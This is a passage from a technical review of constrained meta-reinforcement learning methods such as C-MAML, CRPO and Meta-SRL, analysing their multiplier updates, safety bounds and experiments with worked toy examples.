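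A bound by Chen and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how many updates convergence takes. Let $D(\nu)$ be the highest value that the Lagrangian can reach at a given multiplier, and let $D^*$ be its minimum over all multipliers, reached at $\nu^*$. In task B, $\nu^*=1$ and $D^*=0.2$, the reward of the best safe policy. With the signs changed to suit maximization, the best multiplier found in $K$ updates satisfies

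$$D(\nu_{\text{best}})-D^*\le\frac{(\nu_0-\nu^*)^2}{2\kappa K}+\frac{\kappa\,\big(B+(1-\gamma)d\big)^2}{2(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac1K\sum_{k}\epsilon_k.$$

Here $\nu_0$ is the initial multiplier, $B$ is the largest cost of a single time step, and $\epsilon_k$ is the amount by which policy update $k$ falls short of maximizing the Lagrangian.

Suppose every policy update is perfect, so the last term vanishes, and the program is given the best value of $\kappa$. Starting from $\nu_0=0$ in task B, the bound after five updates is still 0.54, more than twice the reward of the best safe policy. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 576 updates. The bound also covers only the quality of the best multiplier, not the cost of the policies that ran while the program was finding it. Mestres and colleagues likewise point out that methods of this kind do not guarantee that constraints hold during training.

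The first term depends on the squared distance between the initial multiplier and the best one. Meta-training could therefore help by learning a good initial multiplier, which can replace many updates.

### One initial multiplier for different tasks

A good initial multiplier is easy to choose if every task needs the same one. If task A instead needs a multiplier of 4 and task B needs 1, an initial value of zero has an average squared distance of 8.5 from the two. An initial value of 2.5 minimizes that average, reducing it to 2.25, but is still too low for A and too high for B.

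A multiplier that suits one task can fail on another. Starting from $p=0.2$ with a multiplier of 4, the policy in A stays at 0.2, although $p$ could safely rise to 0.8. In B, the same multiplier cuts $p$ to 0.02 in one step. With a multiplier of 1, the policy in B stays exactly at its limit, but the policy in A exceeds its limit on the fourth step. The error in A is milder here, since even always going fast has a cost of only 0.25. In general, a program that has not yet seen the task cannot determine whether its multiplier will make the policy too cautious or let it exceed the limit.

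A single multiplier for all tasks is the right solution when the constraint applies to the average cost across tasks rather than to each task separately. When only the average cost over the two tasks mattered, the best choice was $p=1$ in A and $p=0.15$ in B. A shared multiplier of 1 supports this choice because, at that value, going fast in A is always worthwhile and changing $p$ in B brings no gain. A multiplier learned from average cost therefore tends towards the value that suits a constraint on the average. Only updates within a task can move it to the value that suits that task's own limit, and an inner loop has few updates.

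### C-MAML's inner and outer loops

Daaboul and colleagues use a shared initial multiplier in C-MAML, their constrained version of MAML. Each task begins with a copy of the starting policy and of a multiplier learned in the outer loop. The inner loop then adapts both with TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a trust region. If $L_R$ and $L_C$ are the surrogates for reward and cost that CPO also uses, the policy step in task $i$ solves

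$$\max_{\pi'}\;L_R(\pi')-\nu_i\big(L_C(\pi')-d\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)\le\delta.$$

Because cost appears only in the objective, the best step within the trust region can exceed the cost limit if the multiplier $\nu_i$ is too low, even when the surrogate predicts the cost perfectly.

The outer loop has two multipliers, one for each of its constraints:

$$\mathbb{E}_i\Big[J_{R,i}(\phi_i)-\nu\big(J_{C,i}(\phi_i)-d\big)-\eta\big(J_{C,i}(\theta)-d\big)\Big].$$

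The multiplier $\nu$ sets the penalty on the average cost of the adapted policies $\phi_i$, and $\eta$ sets the penalty on the average cost of the starting policy $\theta$. Each multiplier rises when the corresponding average exceeds the limit and falls when it is below the limit.

C-MAML uses the first-order shortcut, which leaves out how the inner steps change with the starting policy. This affects the gradients of the first two terms, because the starting policy influences the adapted policies only through the inner loop. The third term, the starting policy's cost, depends on $\theta$ directly, so its gradient contains no Jacobian to approximate and gives the outer loop one accurate signal about safety.

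Nothing in Meta-CPO's outer loop favors a safe starting policy, and the added constraint addresses this. But the constraint limits only the average cost over tasks, so it would still allow the Meta-CPO update that moved the starting policy from 0.2 to 0.244, where the average cost is only 0.15.

#### A cost critic shared by all tasks

To estimate the starting policy's cost, C-MAML trains a cost critic, a network that predicts the expected cost from a given state onwards. The critic learns from the starting policy's episodes in all tasks. In each new task, the inner loop begins with a copy of this critic, which already contains some information about cost, whereas the network that predicts reward starts from random values.

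The critic can be shared because Daaboul and colleagues use one cost function for all tasks. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the robot can observe. If the state shows whether the floor is wet, tasks A and B can share a cost function that charges 0.25 for going fast on a dry floor and 1 on a wet one, and the critic can tell the two situations apart. If the floor looks the same in both tasks, the critic can at best predict the average of the two tasks' costs. At $p=0.2$ it would predict 0.125, when the true cost is 0.05 in A and 0.2 in B.

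There is also a problem with the published formula for the starting policy's gradient. It weights the log-probability of each action by the critic's value for the state, which is the same for every action. Such a weight produces no push on average. In the fast/slow example, the derivative of the log-probability is $1-p$ for fast and $-p$ for slow, and with a common weight $V$ the expected gradient is

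$$p(1-p)V+(1-p)(-p)V=0.$$

The weight can make costly actions less likely only if it depends on the action, as the cost advantage does. The critic can help estimate that advantage, and the extra term has an effect in the experiments, so the implementation presumably uses the cost advantage or a similar weight.

### C-MAML's experiments

Daaboul and colleagues tested C-MAML on a simulated point robot that must reach a goal among obstacles. Most results come from an environment with ten hazards and ten vases, which usually block the direct path to the goal. Its 106 tasks are all the layouts generated from random seeds 0 to 300 that place the goal within a 140-degree arc in front of the robot.

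Meta-training and adaptation both draw on the same small set of 106 layouts, and Daaboul and colleagues do not describe holding any back for testing. The results therefore show how well the starting policy adapts to layouts from a set it trained on, but give little evidence about new ones. Cho and Sun tested Meta-CPO on layouts from outside the training ranges, which is harder.

#### With and without the starting policy's constraint

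One experiment compares an adjustable $\eta$ with $\eta$ fixed at zero, which removes the constraint on the starting policy. During meta-training, the adjustable $\eta$ kept cost at a safer distance from the limit, while cost was volatile with $\eta$ fixed at zero. During adaptation, with a cost limit of 5, both versions occasionally exceeded the limit, but the one with an adjustable $\eta$ stayed within it more consistently.

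This is evidence that the constraint improves safety, but it also shows that C-MAML is not safe at every step. Testing whether the constraint compensates for the first-order approximation would require a third version with the full Jacobian, which the comparison lacks. Cho and Sun tested only the full Jacobian, so neither paper shows how much the approximation reduces safety.

#### Four starting policies

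A second experiment uses TRPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 5 to adapt four starting policies to the 106 tasks. The starting policies are a random policy, one pretrained with TRPO-Lagrangian, one trained with ordinary MAML, and one trained with C-MAML.

| Starting policy | Cost limit during earlier training | Speed of adaptation | Cost during adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No earlier training | Slower than C-MAML | No direct comparison reported |
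| Pretrained with TRPO-Lagrangian | Yes | Faster than C-MAML | Higher than C-MAML |
| MAML | No | Faster than C-MAML | Higher than C-MAML |
| C-MAML | Yes | Faster than random | Close to the limit |

C-MAML gives up some speed to lower cost. Daaboul and colleagues say the pretrained and MAML policies had higher costs because they did not attend to safety. That explanation fits MAML, which trained on reward alone, but the pretrained policy had trained with a cost multiplier too. Its costs were more likely higher because its training did not prepare it to adapt.

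"Close to the limit" describes the average cost over all tasks. If costs vary between layouts and are spread evenly around an average of 5, about half of the layouts exceed the limit. The published curves show standard deviations but not the highest cost on any task, so they cannot show that the policy stays within the limit on every task. Additional curves average the results over three random seeds.

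An easier environment gives clearer evidence about the starting policy. It has 107 layouts, a cost limit of 0.75, and about half as many obstacles as the harder environment. C-MAML adapted much faster there than the random and pretrained policies. The pretrained policy did not improve after its first step and kept earning low reward. But C-MAML's average cost fell to the limit only after ten steps, so the starting policy and the early adapted policies were over the limit on average, despite the constraint on the starting policy.

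#### CPO in place of the multiplier

C-MAML can also use other constrained updates in its inner loop. Daaboul and colleagues replaced TRPO-Lagrangian with CPO, raised the cost limit to 10, and adapted all four kinds of starting policy with CPO. C-MAML stayed within this limit, and its reward and cost followed a similar course to the Lagrangian version's.

The result shows that the outer loop does not depend on a particular inner update, but the two versions had different cost limits, so it is unclear which update is safer. A fair comparison would give both the same limit and report the cost after each of the first few steps, when the multiplier's lag matters most.

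### Multipliers that react faster

Several researchers have tried to reduce the lag by changing how the multiplier is updated. They studied training on a single task, but the same changes could be used in an inner loop.

#### Control theory

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as the output of a controller meant to hold cost at the limit. The ordinary multiplier step adds up past excesses of cost over the limit, which engineers call integral control. As a result, the multiplier typically runs a quarter of a cycle behind cost, and the two can oscillate throughout training. In the continuous-time version of the method, the curvature of the Lagrangian damps these oscillations. Task B has no such damping because the curvatures of reward and cost cancel at the balancing multiplier of 1.

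Their remedy adds two terms. If $u_k$ is the measured excess over the limit in batch $k$, a simplified form of the rule is

$$\nu_k=\max\big(0,\;K_I S_k+K_P u_k+K_D(u_k-u_{k-1})\big),$$

where $S_k$ is the running sum of excesses, kept at or above zero. The proportional term, with weight $K_P$, reacts to the current excess and adds damping. The derivative term, with weight $K_D$, reacts to the latest change, so it can respond to rising cost before the policy reaches the limit. The three terms together make up a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. The policy step uses $\nu_k$ immediately, which also removes the delay of one batch in the table above.

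In task B, with $K_I=1$ and no other terms, removing that delay lowers the cost after five steps from 0.84 to 0.72. Adding a proportional term with $K_P=5$ lowers it to 0.32, and the cost never exceeds 0.39, but the final policy is still 60% over the limit. The program runs the same first three policies as before, because neither term reacts until the cost exceeds the limit. A derivative term could react sooner, but it amplifies noise in the cost estimates.

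Stooke and colleagues report the best results on Safety Gym as of 2020. In one task with a cost limit of 200, the ordinary multiplier oscillated throughout training, while PID control damped the oscillations and kept cost within the limit. But *Saute RL* (2022), which introduces a competing method, found no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. In a car navigation task, average cost during training was 13.7 with PID control, 16.7 with TRPO-Lagrangian and 19.9 with the unmodified baseline. The costliest 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID control, compared with at least 64 with TRPO-Lagrangian. PID control may therefore need careful tuning for each task, which is difficult when adaptation lasts only a few steps.

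#### Learning the multiplier's step size

Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, let the program tune $\kappa$ while it trains. Their method, MetaL, repeats four operations:

1. Update the multiplier with the current step size, using recorded episode costs.
2. Update the policy and the value network on part of a batch of recorded experience, with the reward reduced by the multiplier times the cost.
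3. Measure the value network's prediction error on the rest of the batch.
4. Differentiate this error with respect to the multiplier's step size, and adjust the step size to reduce it.

The last operation differentiates through the earlier updates, much as MAML's outer loop differentiates through the inner one, but MetaL does this within one task and learns a single number. Its outer objective is a prediction error, which Calian and colleagues found worked best of the several objectives they tried. This objective does not directly require the policy to stay below the cost limit during training.

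That choice fits their aim of handling soft constraints, where a violation is undesirable but not catastrophic. These include tasks whose limits no successful policy can meet. In such tasks the cost stays above the limit, so an ordinary multiplier keeps growing until cost completely outweighs reward. MetaL is designed to find a compromise between the two instead. Calian and colleagues tested it on four simulated control problems: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with two-legged, four-legged and humanoid bodies. They report that it consistently outperformed the alternatives, which included a fixed penalty and a learned multiplier with a constant step size.

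An outer loop could learn $\kappa$ from many tasks in the same way, with the cost after a few inner steps as its objective. But in task B, no value of $\kappa$ can prevent the costs of 0.25 and 0.45, because the multiplier stays at zero until after those policies have been chosen. A learned initial multiplier could prevent them, but only if its value suits the task.

#### Matching the policy step to the multiplier

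Chen and colleagues adapt the policy's step size instead. The curvature of the Lagrangian depends on the multiplier. If $L_R$ and $L_C$ now denote bounds on the curvature of reward and cost, the corresponding bound for the Lagrangian is

$$L(\nu)=L_R+\nu L_C.$$

A step that is safe at a low multiplier can therefore be far too long at a high one. Chen and colleagues derive two upper bounds on the error of a policy step. The step sizes that minimize them are

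$$\alpha=\frac{1}{2L(\nu)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\alpha=\frac{\mu}{2L(\nu)^2},$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly the Lagrangian curves around its optimum. If $L_R$ and $L_C$ are equal, raising the multiplier from 1 to 5 divides the first step size by 3 and the second by 9.

The derivation assumes that the Lagrangian has a single optimum and curvature of at least $\mu$ everywhere. Neural-network policies generally violate this assumption, and so does task B, where the Lagrangian is flat at the balancing multiplier. Chen and colleagues combined a practical version of the method with two existing Lagrangian algorithms and tested it in four simulated environments. It performed at least as well as constant learning rates, and training was more stable.

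During adaptation, the rule would mainly help by limiting overcorrection. With $\kappa=10$ in task B, a multiplier of 7.2 cut $p$ from 0.13 to 0.005 in one step. Dividing that step by $1+\nu$ would have left $p$ at 0.09, from which the policy could recover quickly. The rule would not reduce the initial overshoot, because it leaves the step size unchanged while the multiplier is zero. The costs would still rise from 0.10 to 0.15, 0.25 and 0.45 before the penalty had any effect.

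## Switching between reward and cost steps: Meta-SRL

*CRPO* introduces constraint-rectified policy optimization, which doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier and so avoids the lag of one. The algorithm checks the cost before every update, then takes a step that either raises reward or lowers cost. Khattar and colleagues use CRPO as the inner loop of Meta-SRL (meta-safe reinforcement learning), which learns a starting policy and an inner step size from a sequence of tasks.

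### How CRPO chooses each step

Each CRPO update has three parts:

1. Estimate the action values $Q$ of the current policy, for reward and for cost.
2. Use them to estimate the policy's expected cost, $\hat J_C$.
3. If $\hat J_C\le d+\eta$, add the policy to a list and take a step that raises reward. Otherwise, take a step that lowers cost.

The tolerance $\eta$ is a small allowance above the cost limit. If the policy exceeds more than one limit, the program picks any one of them and lowers that cost. The steps can use any policy-gradient method. The theory uses the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the matrix $H$ from CPO. When the policy has a separate parameter for each action in each state, this amounts to adding a multiple of each action's estimated value to its parameter, so the program doesn't need to invert a matrix.

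The table below uses task B of the fast/slow example again, where going fast costs 1 and the cost limit is 0.2. Costs are exact, there is no tolerance, and the updates are ordinary gradient steps of size 5. For comparison, the table also repeats the costs of the multiplier method with $\kappa=1$.

| Policy steps taken | Cost with CRPO | CRPO's next step | Cost with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
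| 0 | 0.10 | Raise reward | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.15 | Raise reward | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Lower cost | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.11 | Raise reward | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.18 | Raise reward | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.31 | Lower cost | 0.84 |

CRPO does not prevent the first violation, because it checks only the current policy's cost and does not predict the cost after the step. But it takes a cost step immediately afterward. If the policy starts out safe in task B, its cost can never exceed 0.36, the cost after one reward step from exactly the limit. A tolerance of 0.05 would raise this maximum to 0.46.

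Xu, Liang and Lan, who developed CRPO, compared it with a multiplier method on two simulated control problems, using trust-region steps for both methods. In one problem, a cart balanced a pole and incurred costs for entering certain areas or letting the pole tilt too far. In the other, a two-link arm called an acrobot had to swing its end to a given height without applying torque while a link swung in a prohibited direction. Over ten random seeds, CRPO kept costs almost exactly at the limits. The multiplier method ended with a safe policy too, but it took longer and tended to enforce the limits too strongly or too weakly, even with the best step size they found.

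Their theory also favors CRPO. For neural-network policies, the bound on its excess cost shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of updates, apart from an error that depends on the network's width. The best earlier bound they cite for a multiplier method shrinks in proportion to one over the fourth root. Reducing the excess tenfold would take 100 times as many updates with CRPO and 10,000 times with the multiplier method. An inner loop of five or ten steps is too short for either rate to matter much.

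### Which policy the guarantee covers

CRPO returns a policy drawn uniformly at random from its list. Every policy on the list has passed the cost check, so if the estimates are exact, none of them exceeds the limit by more than $\eta$. The harder part of the proof is showing that the list is not empty and that its policies earn enough reward, which requires a sufficiently large $\eta$.

In the five-step run above, the list contains the policies with costs of 0.10, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.18, so the returned policy has an average cost of about 0.135. The policy with a cost of 0.25 failed the check. CRPO never checked the last policy, with a cost of 0.31, because the final update produced it. Returning the last policy instead of drawing from the list would give the least safe of the six, and the theorem would not apply to that policy.

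Policies that fail the check can also outnumber those that pass. In task A, where going fast has a cost of 0.25, the cost gradient is only a quarter of the reward gradient, so undoing one reward step can take several cost steps. Once the policy reaches the limit, five or six policies exceed it for every one that meets it. They exceed it by at most 12% here, but a larger excess would not change the guarantee, because it excludes these policies.

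Khattar and colleagues also found a gap in CRPO's proof when action values are estimated. The proof shows that either the list contains at least half of the policies, or its policies earn at least as much reward on average as the best safe policy. The second case can occur because a policy that breaks the limit may earn more than any safe one. The list could then be very short, and estimation errors from the whole run may not be small when averaged over so few policies. Khattar and colleagues repair the proof by assuming that the listed policies do not outperform the best safe policy by too much in total, which ensures that the list contains a fixed fraction of the run's policies.

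### Learning from the bound instead of the outcome

MAML's outer loop improves the starting policy by differentiating the adapted policy's performance. Meta-SRL works on an upper bound for that performance, so it needs no derivative of the inner loop. For task $t$, let $\pi_{t,0}$ be the starting policy, $\pi_t^*$ the best safe policy, $\hat\pi_t$ the returned policy and $\alpha_t$ the step size. With exact action values, $K$ steps of CRPO guarantee

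$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_{C,t}(\hat\pi_t)\big]-d_t\;\le\;\frac{2}{\alpha_tK}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_t^*}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*\,\|\,\pi_{t,0})\big]+\frac{4\alpha_t\,c_{\max}^2\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

The shortfall in reward, $J_{R,t}(\pi_t^*)-\mathbb{E}[J_{R,t}(\hat\pi_t)]$, has the same bound. Here $\nu_t^*$ describes how often the best policy visits each state, $c_{\max}$ is the largest reward or cost of one time step, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is small if the starting policy is close to the best one, or if the steps are large and numerous enough to cover the distance between them. The second term grows with the step size.

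After each task, Meta-SRL adjusts the starting policy and the step size to lower this bound, then uses the new values in the next task. This is online learning, in which a program must make a choice before each round and gets feedback on it only afterwards.

The program doesn't have the best policy, so it uses the returned policy instead. It also has to estimate how often the returned policy visits each state, although most of the data in the task came from other policies. It does this with DualDICE, which estimates how much more or less often each state and action would occur under the returned policy than in the recorded episodes.

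Lowering the average KL divergence pulls the starting policy towards an average of the policies returned so far, with each policy weighted in each state by how often it visits that state. Suppose one task's policy spends 30% of its time at a junction and always turns left there, while another task's policy spends 1% of its time there and always turns right. The starting policy that minimizes the average divergence turns left about 97% of the time, since $0.30/0.31\approx0.97$. An unweighted average would turn left half of the time.

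#### The learned step size

For a given starting policy, the step size that minimizes the bound is proportional to the square root of the distance to the best policy, measured by KL divergence. Tasks whose best policies are four times as far away therefore need steps twice as large. Meta-SRL learns the step size from experience, using a similar loss with an added term for estimation error.

Substituting the returned policy causes a problem when the step size is far too small. The policy barely moves, so the estimated distance to the solution is also too small. In task A, a run that starts at $p=0.5$ and returns $p=0.52$ gives an estimated distance of 0.0008, while the true distance, to $p=0.8$, is 0.19. The update then favors small steps again. Khattar and colleagues' analysis requires the step size to stay above a fixed positive minimum, which keeps it from shrinking to zero but does not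 correct the estimate.

### How similar tasks tighten the bound

Khattar and colleagues measure the similarity of $T$ tasks by

$$D^{*2}=\min_{\pi_0}\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_t^*}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*\,\|\,\pi_0)\big].$$

$D^*$ is the average distance from the best common starting policy $\pi_0$ to each task's best policy, so a smaller value means more similar tasks. If a task has several best policies, the definition uses the ones that make $D^*$ largest. When all tasks share one best policy, $D^*$ is zero.

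The best safe policy goes fast with probability $p=0.8$ in task A and $p=0.2$ in task B. If the two tasks are equally likely, the common policy closest to both has $p=0.5$, and $D^{*2}\approx0.19$. If a task in which going fast costs 0.8 replaces A, the best safe policy for that task has $p=0.25$. The closest common policy then has $p=0.225$, and $D^{*2}$ falls to about 0.0018.

The simplest theorem assumes that the program learns each task's best policy afterwards and knows $D^*$ in advance. Let $\bar R_0$ be the shortfall in reward averaged over tasks, and $\bar R_i$ the average excess over the $i$-th cost limit. Both then satisfy

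$$\bar R_0,\;\bar R_i\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T}+D^{*2}}\right).$$

The notation $\mathcal O$ hides constant factors. The term $\log T/T$ arises because the best starting policy is not known at the outset, and it shrinks toward zero as the number of tasks grows. The rest of the bound is proportional to $D^*/\sqrt K$. It is about ten times smaller for the more similar pair of tasks, so that pair can reach the same bound with about a hundredth of the inner steps.

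When the program has to rely on returned policies and estimated visits, the bound becomes

$$\bar R_i\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac{\mathcal{E}_T}{T}+\hat D^{*2}}\right),\qquad i=0,1,\dots,p,$$

where $p$ is here the number of cost limits, $\hat D^*$ measures similarity between the returned policies, and $\mathcal E_T$ adds up the estimation errors of all tasks. More tasks do not remove the average error $\mathcal E_T/T$. It shrinks mainly when each task has more inner steps, and fast adaptation is meant to avoid those.

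#### A good start that is unsafe

The best starting policy by this measure can far exceed the cost limit, because its loss measures only distance from past solutions and doesn't include cost. With $p=0.5$, the cost in task B is 0.5, two and a half times the limit. The average cost over A and B is 0.31, so the policy would break the limit even if it applied only to the average across tasks.

CRPO can start from an unsafe policy, and in task B it would quickly recover. Over five steps from $p=0.5$, it would collect data with policies whose costs are 0.50, 0.22, 0.11, 0.16 and 0.28. It would add only the policies with costs of 0.11 and 0.16 to the list. The returned policy is comfortably safe, but the other three policies exceed the limit while collecting data.

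#### The size of the bound

The hidden constants matter when $K$ is small. Take a grid of 16 squares with four possible moves, a discount factor of 0.9, and rewards and costs of at most 1 per time step. Even with exact action values, the ideal starting policy and the best step size, the single-task bound averaged over many tasks comes to

$$\sqrt{\frac{32\,D^{*2}\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3K}}.$$

For eight inner steps, the bound on excess cost is about 220 for the dissimilar tasks ($D^{*2}=0.19$) and about 21 for the similar ones ($D^{*2}=0.0018$). An episode can cost at most 10, so neither bound excludes any policy. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about 395,000 steps for the dissimilar tasks and 3,700 for the similar ones. The theorem shows why similar tasks should help, but its bound is too loose to be useful for a short inner loop.

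#### Tasks that drift over time

If tasks change gradually, a single starting policy may suit none of them for long. Khattar and colleagues therefore also compare Meta-SRL with a sequence of starting policies $\psi_t^*$, one per task. The task-relatedness $\hat V_\psi^2$ is the average distance from these to the returned policies. With a learned step size, their bound is equivalent to

$$\bar R_i\le\mathcal O\!\left(\frac{1}{K\sqrt T}+\frac{\mathcal E_T}{KT}+\frac{1}{K^{3/4}\sqrt T}\sqrt{\hat V_\psi^2+\frac{B_T}{T}}\right),$$

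where $B_T=\mathcal E_T+\min\{\tilde{\mathcal E}_T+\mathcal P_T,\;\mathcal E_T+\mathcal S_T\}$.

The path length $\mathcal P_T$ is the sum of the changes from each $\psi_t^*$ to the next, $\mathcal S_T$ is the sum of their squares, and $\tilde{\mathcal E}_T$ is the sum of the square roots of the estimation errors. A sequence that follows the tasks closely has a small $\hat V_\psi$, but its path is long if the tasks change abruptly.

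This bound appears to be too strong. With exact losses and a fixed $\psi^*$, it goes to zero as the number of tasks grows, however different the tasks are. But with one inner step, CRPO can only return the starting policy, which the program chose before seeing the task. If the left/right tasks L and R arrive in random order, such a policy cannot earn close to the full reward of 1 without an average cost close to 0.5. The error seems to come from a step-size term in the published proof, which is counted only once even though the total loss includes it for every task. Counting it for all $T$ tasks gives a bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$ but does not vanish with more tasks.

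### Experiments on grids and simulated robots

Khattar and colleagues tested Meta-SRL in four environments. In Frozen Lake, the program crosses a grid of ice, receiving a reward of 2 for reaching the goal and a cost of 1 for falling into a hole. The cost limit is 0.3. In the acrobot environment, each of the robot's two links must not swing in a particular direction. A two-dimensional cheetah must run at a target speed while keeping its head near a given height, and a humanoid must walk in a given direction while holding its arms close to 45 degrees.

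| Environment | Number of tasks | What varies | Similar tasks | Dissimilar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10 | Position of the holes | Grids differ from the first in one square | Chance of solid ice between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Acrobot | 50 | Link masses and centers of gravity | Noise with variance 0.1 | Noise with variance 0.3 |
| Half-Cheetah | 100 | Target speed | 0.35–0.65 m/s | 0–1 m/s |
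| Humanoid | 250 | Walking direction | Within 45° of straight ahead | Same range as published |

The humanoid's identical ranges are probably a misprint, but as described, the two settings do not differ.

All the methods adapt with CRPO but start from different policies. One starts from a random policy and another from a policy trained on a single earlier task. "Simple averaging" starts from the mean of policies trained separately from random starts, and "follow the average leader" averages earlier policies as the tasks arrive, without weighting them by state visits.

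With dissimilar tasks, Meta-SRL reached high reward and met the cost limits faster than the alternatives. On the acrobot, the single-task policy earned high reward but broke both limits. On the cheetah, it failed to meet the limit within ten steps, and on the humanoid, it met the limit but did not learn to walk well. Follow the average leader did poorly on Frozen Lake, where the position of the holes determines which states matter.

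Meta-SRL had less of an advantage when the tasks were similar. The single-task policy and follow-the-average-leader were competitive on Frozen Lake and the acrobot, and the single-task policy also did well on the cheetah. This is plausible, since a policy from a nearly identical task is already close to the solution. Simple averaging did poorly even on similar tasks, and Khattar and colleagues suspect that the averaged policies interfered with each other.

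The results are learning curves from ten runs per method on the test task, with no table of final costs. The comparison includes no other constrained meta-learning method, so it supports the choice of starting policy and step size more than the use of CRPO in the inner loop. The theorems cover policies with a separate parameter for each pair of state and action, which fits the Frozen Lake experiments but not the robot ones.

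Adaptation took eight steps on Frozen Lake, with five episodes per step, and five steps on the acrobot. If CRPO checks the cost using only five episodes, it will often be wrong. A policy that falls into a hole in half of its episodes has a 19% chance of falling at most once in five, which would put its measured cost below 0.3 and trigger a reward step. A safe policy that falls in 20% of its episodes has a 26% chance of falling at least twice in five, which would trigger an unnecessary cost step. CRPO's estimated action values can reduce this noise if they carry over information from earlier steps.

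### Knowing in advance what is unsafe

Meta-SRL has to run the policy in each new task to measure its cost, so it can detect a violation only afterward. Two other methods, for tasks that arrive in sequence, avoid this by using safety information from the start.

Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015), in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, place the limit on the policy's parameters. Each task $t$ comes with a matrix $A_t$ and a vector $b_t$, and its parameters $\theta_t$ must satisfy

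$$A_t\theta_t\le b_t,\qquad \theta_t=Ls_t.$$

The matrix $L$ holds building blocks that all tasks share, and the vector $s_t$ holds the coefficients that combine them for one task. Earlier tasks may recur, so the program has to keep doing well on all of them. After each round, it improves $L$ and the coefficients without regard to safety, then moves them to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints of every task seen so far. It finds these values by solving two standard convex problems in turn, using a distance suited to the learning problem.

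Bou Ammar and colleagues prove that, over $R$ rounds, the total loss exceeds that of the best fixed safe choice by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt R$, so the average excess per round goes to zero as $R$ grows. The proof replaces each round's loss with a linear approximation. Unlike the proofs of Meta-SRL's theorems, the proof doesn't need a bound on constraint violations, because the final move enforces the constraints directly.

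The difficulty is finding $A_t$ and $b_t$. If a robot's average torque is a weighted sum of its sensor readings, a limit on that torque in a given state is a linear inequality in the weights. But writing down a limit on collisions would require knowing how every choice of weights affects the robot's path. In the fast/slow example, the constraint is $\theta\le1.39$ in task A and $\theta\le-1.39$ in task B, so supplying the right one requires already knowing which task it is.

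Bou Ammar and colleagues varied the physical parameters of a mass on a spring, a cart with a pole and a four-rotor drone to create ten tasks for each system. They chose the safe parameter regions themselves. Without constraints, their method started better and learned faster on the spring and the cart than ordinary policy gradients and an earlier lifelong method. Each round used 50 episodes of 150 steps. The drone needed 10,000 rounds, or 75 million time steps, which is far more than an inner loop of a few dozen episodes.

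*All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (Yuan, Xu and Zhu, 2025) restricts actions instead of parameters, using a mask that makes unsafe actions very unlikely. To protect the first episode, the mask must identify the unsafe actions in each state before the policy tries them. In Frozen Lake, this requires the locations of the holes, which change from task to task. It may also require a model of the dynamics, since a move onto solid ice can still be dangerous if the next slip leads into a hole.

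A mask is also stricter than a limit on expected cost. In task B, the limit allows the policy to go fast in a fifth of its episodes, but a mask that classifies going fast as unsafe would almost never allow it. In the left/right example, a mask without information about which side is dangerous would have to suppress both directions, and the program would almost always wait.

The outer loop of this method exploits patterns in the order of tasks. It assumes that the probability of each task depends on the previous one, and treats the choice of starting parameters as a reinforcement learning problem, with tasks as states and the parameters for the next task as actions. If wet and dry floors alternate, for example, it could choose parameters for a dry floor after each wet one, whereas Meta-SRL's gradual updates would tend towards a compromise between the two. Yuan, Xu and Zhu compare their method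 with Meta-SRL on Frozen Lake, the acrobot, Half-Cheetah and a one-legged hopper. If the mask receives safety information that Meta-SRL has to learn from costs, fewer violations would be partly due to that information and not only to better meta-learning.

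## A closed-form update that stays safe from a safe start

Every inner loop described so far can take a safe policy over the cost limit, even with exact measurements. Xu and Zhu replace the inner step with one that keeps the policy within the limit if it starts safe and certain assumptions hold. This step computes the new policy with an explicit formula, which also simplifies meta-training.

### A penalty on distance in the objective and the constraint

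CPO limits how far a step may move the policy. Xu and Zhu penalize the distance instead. For a single cost limit, working backwards from their published solution gives this problem:

$$\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_R(s,a)\big]-\lambda_R\,\bar D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_C(\pi')+\lambda_C\,\bar D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)\le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, and $L_C$ and $\bar D_{KL}$ are CPO's cost surrogate and average KL divergence. The user fixes the penalty weights $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_C$ before adaptation begins.

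The penalty in the constraint works as a safety margin that grows with the size of the step, so the farther the policy moves, the further below $d$ its predicted cost must be. The quadratic term that Mestres and colleagues add to CPO's constraint serves the same purpose, but it measures distance in parameter space.

### Solving for the policy and its multiplier

The problem has one constraint, so it needs one Lagrange multiplier, $\nu$. Multiplying the constraint by $1-\gamma$ and subtracting it from the objective, with weight $\nu$, leaves a combined advantage $A_R-\nu A_C$ and a combined penalty weight

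$$w=\lambda_R+(1-\gamma)\,\nu\,\lambda_C.$$

Each state can now be treated separately. The best action probabilities maximize the expected combined advantage minus $w$ times the KL divergence from the old probabilities. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to add up to 1, gives

$$\pi'(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_R(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{w}\right).$$

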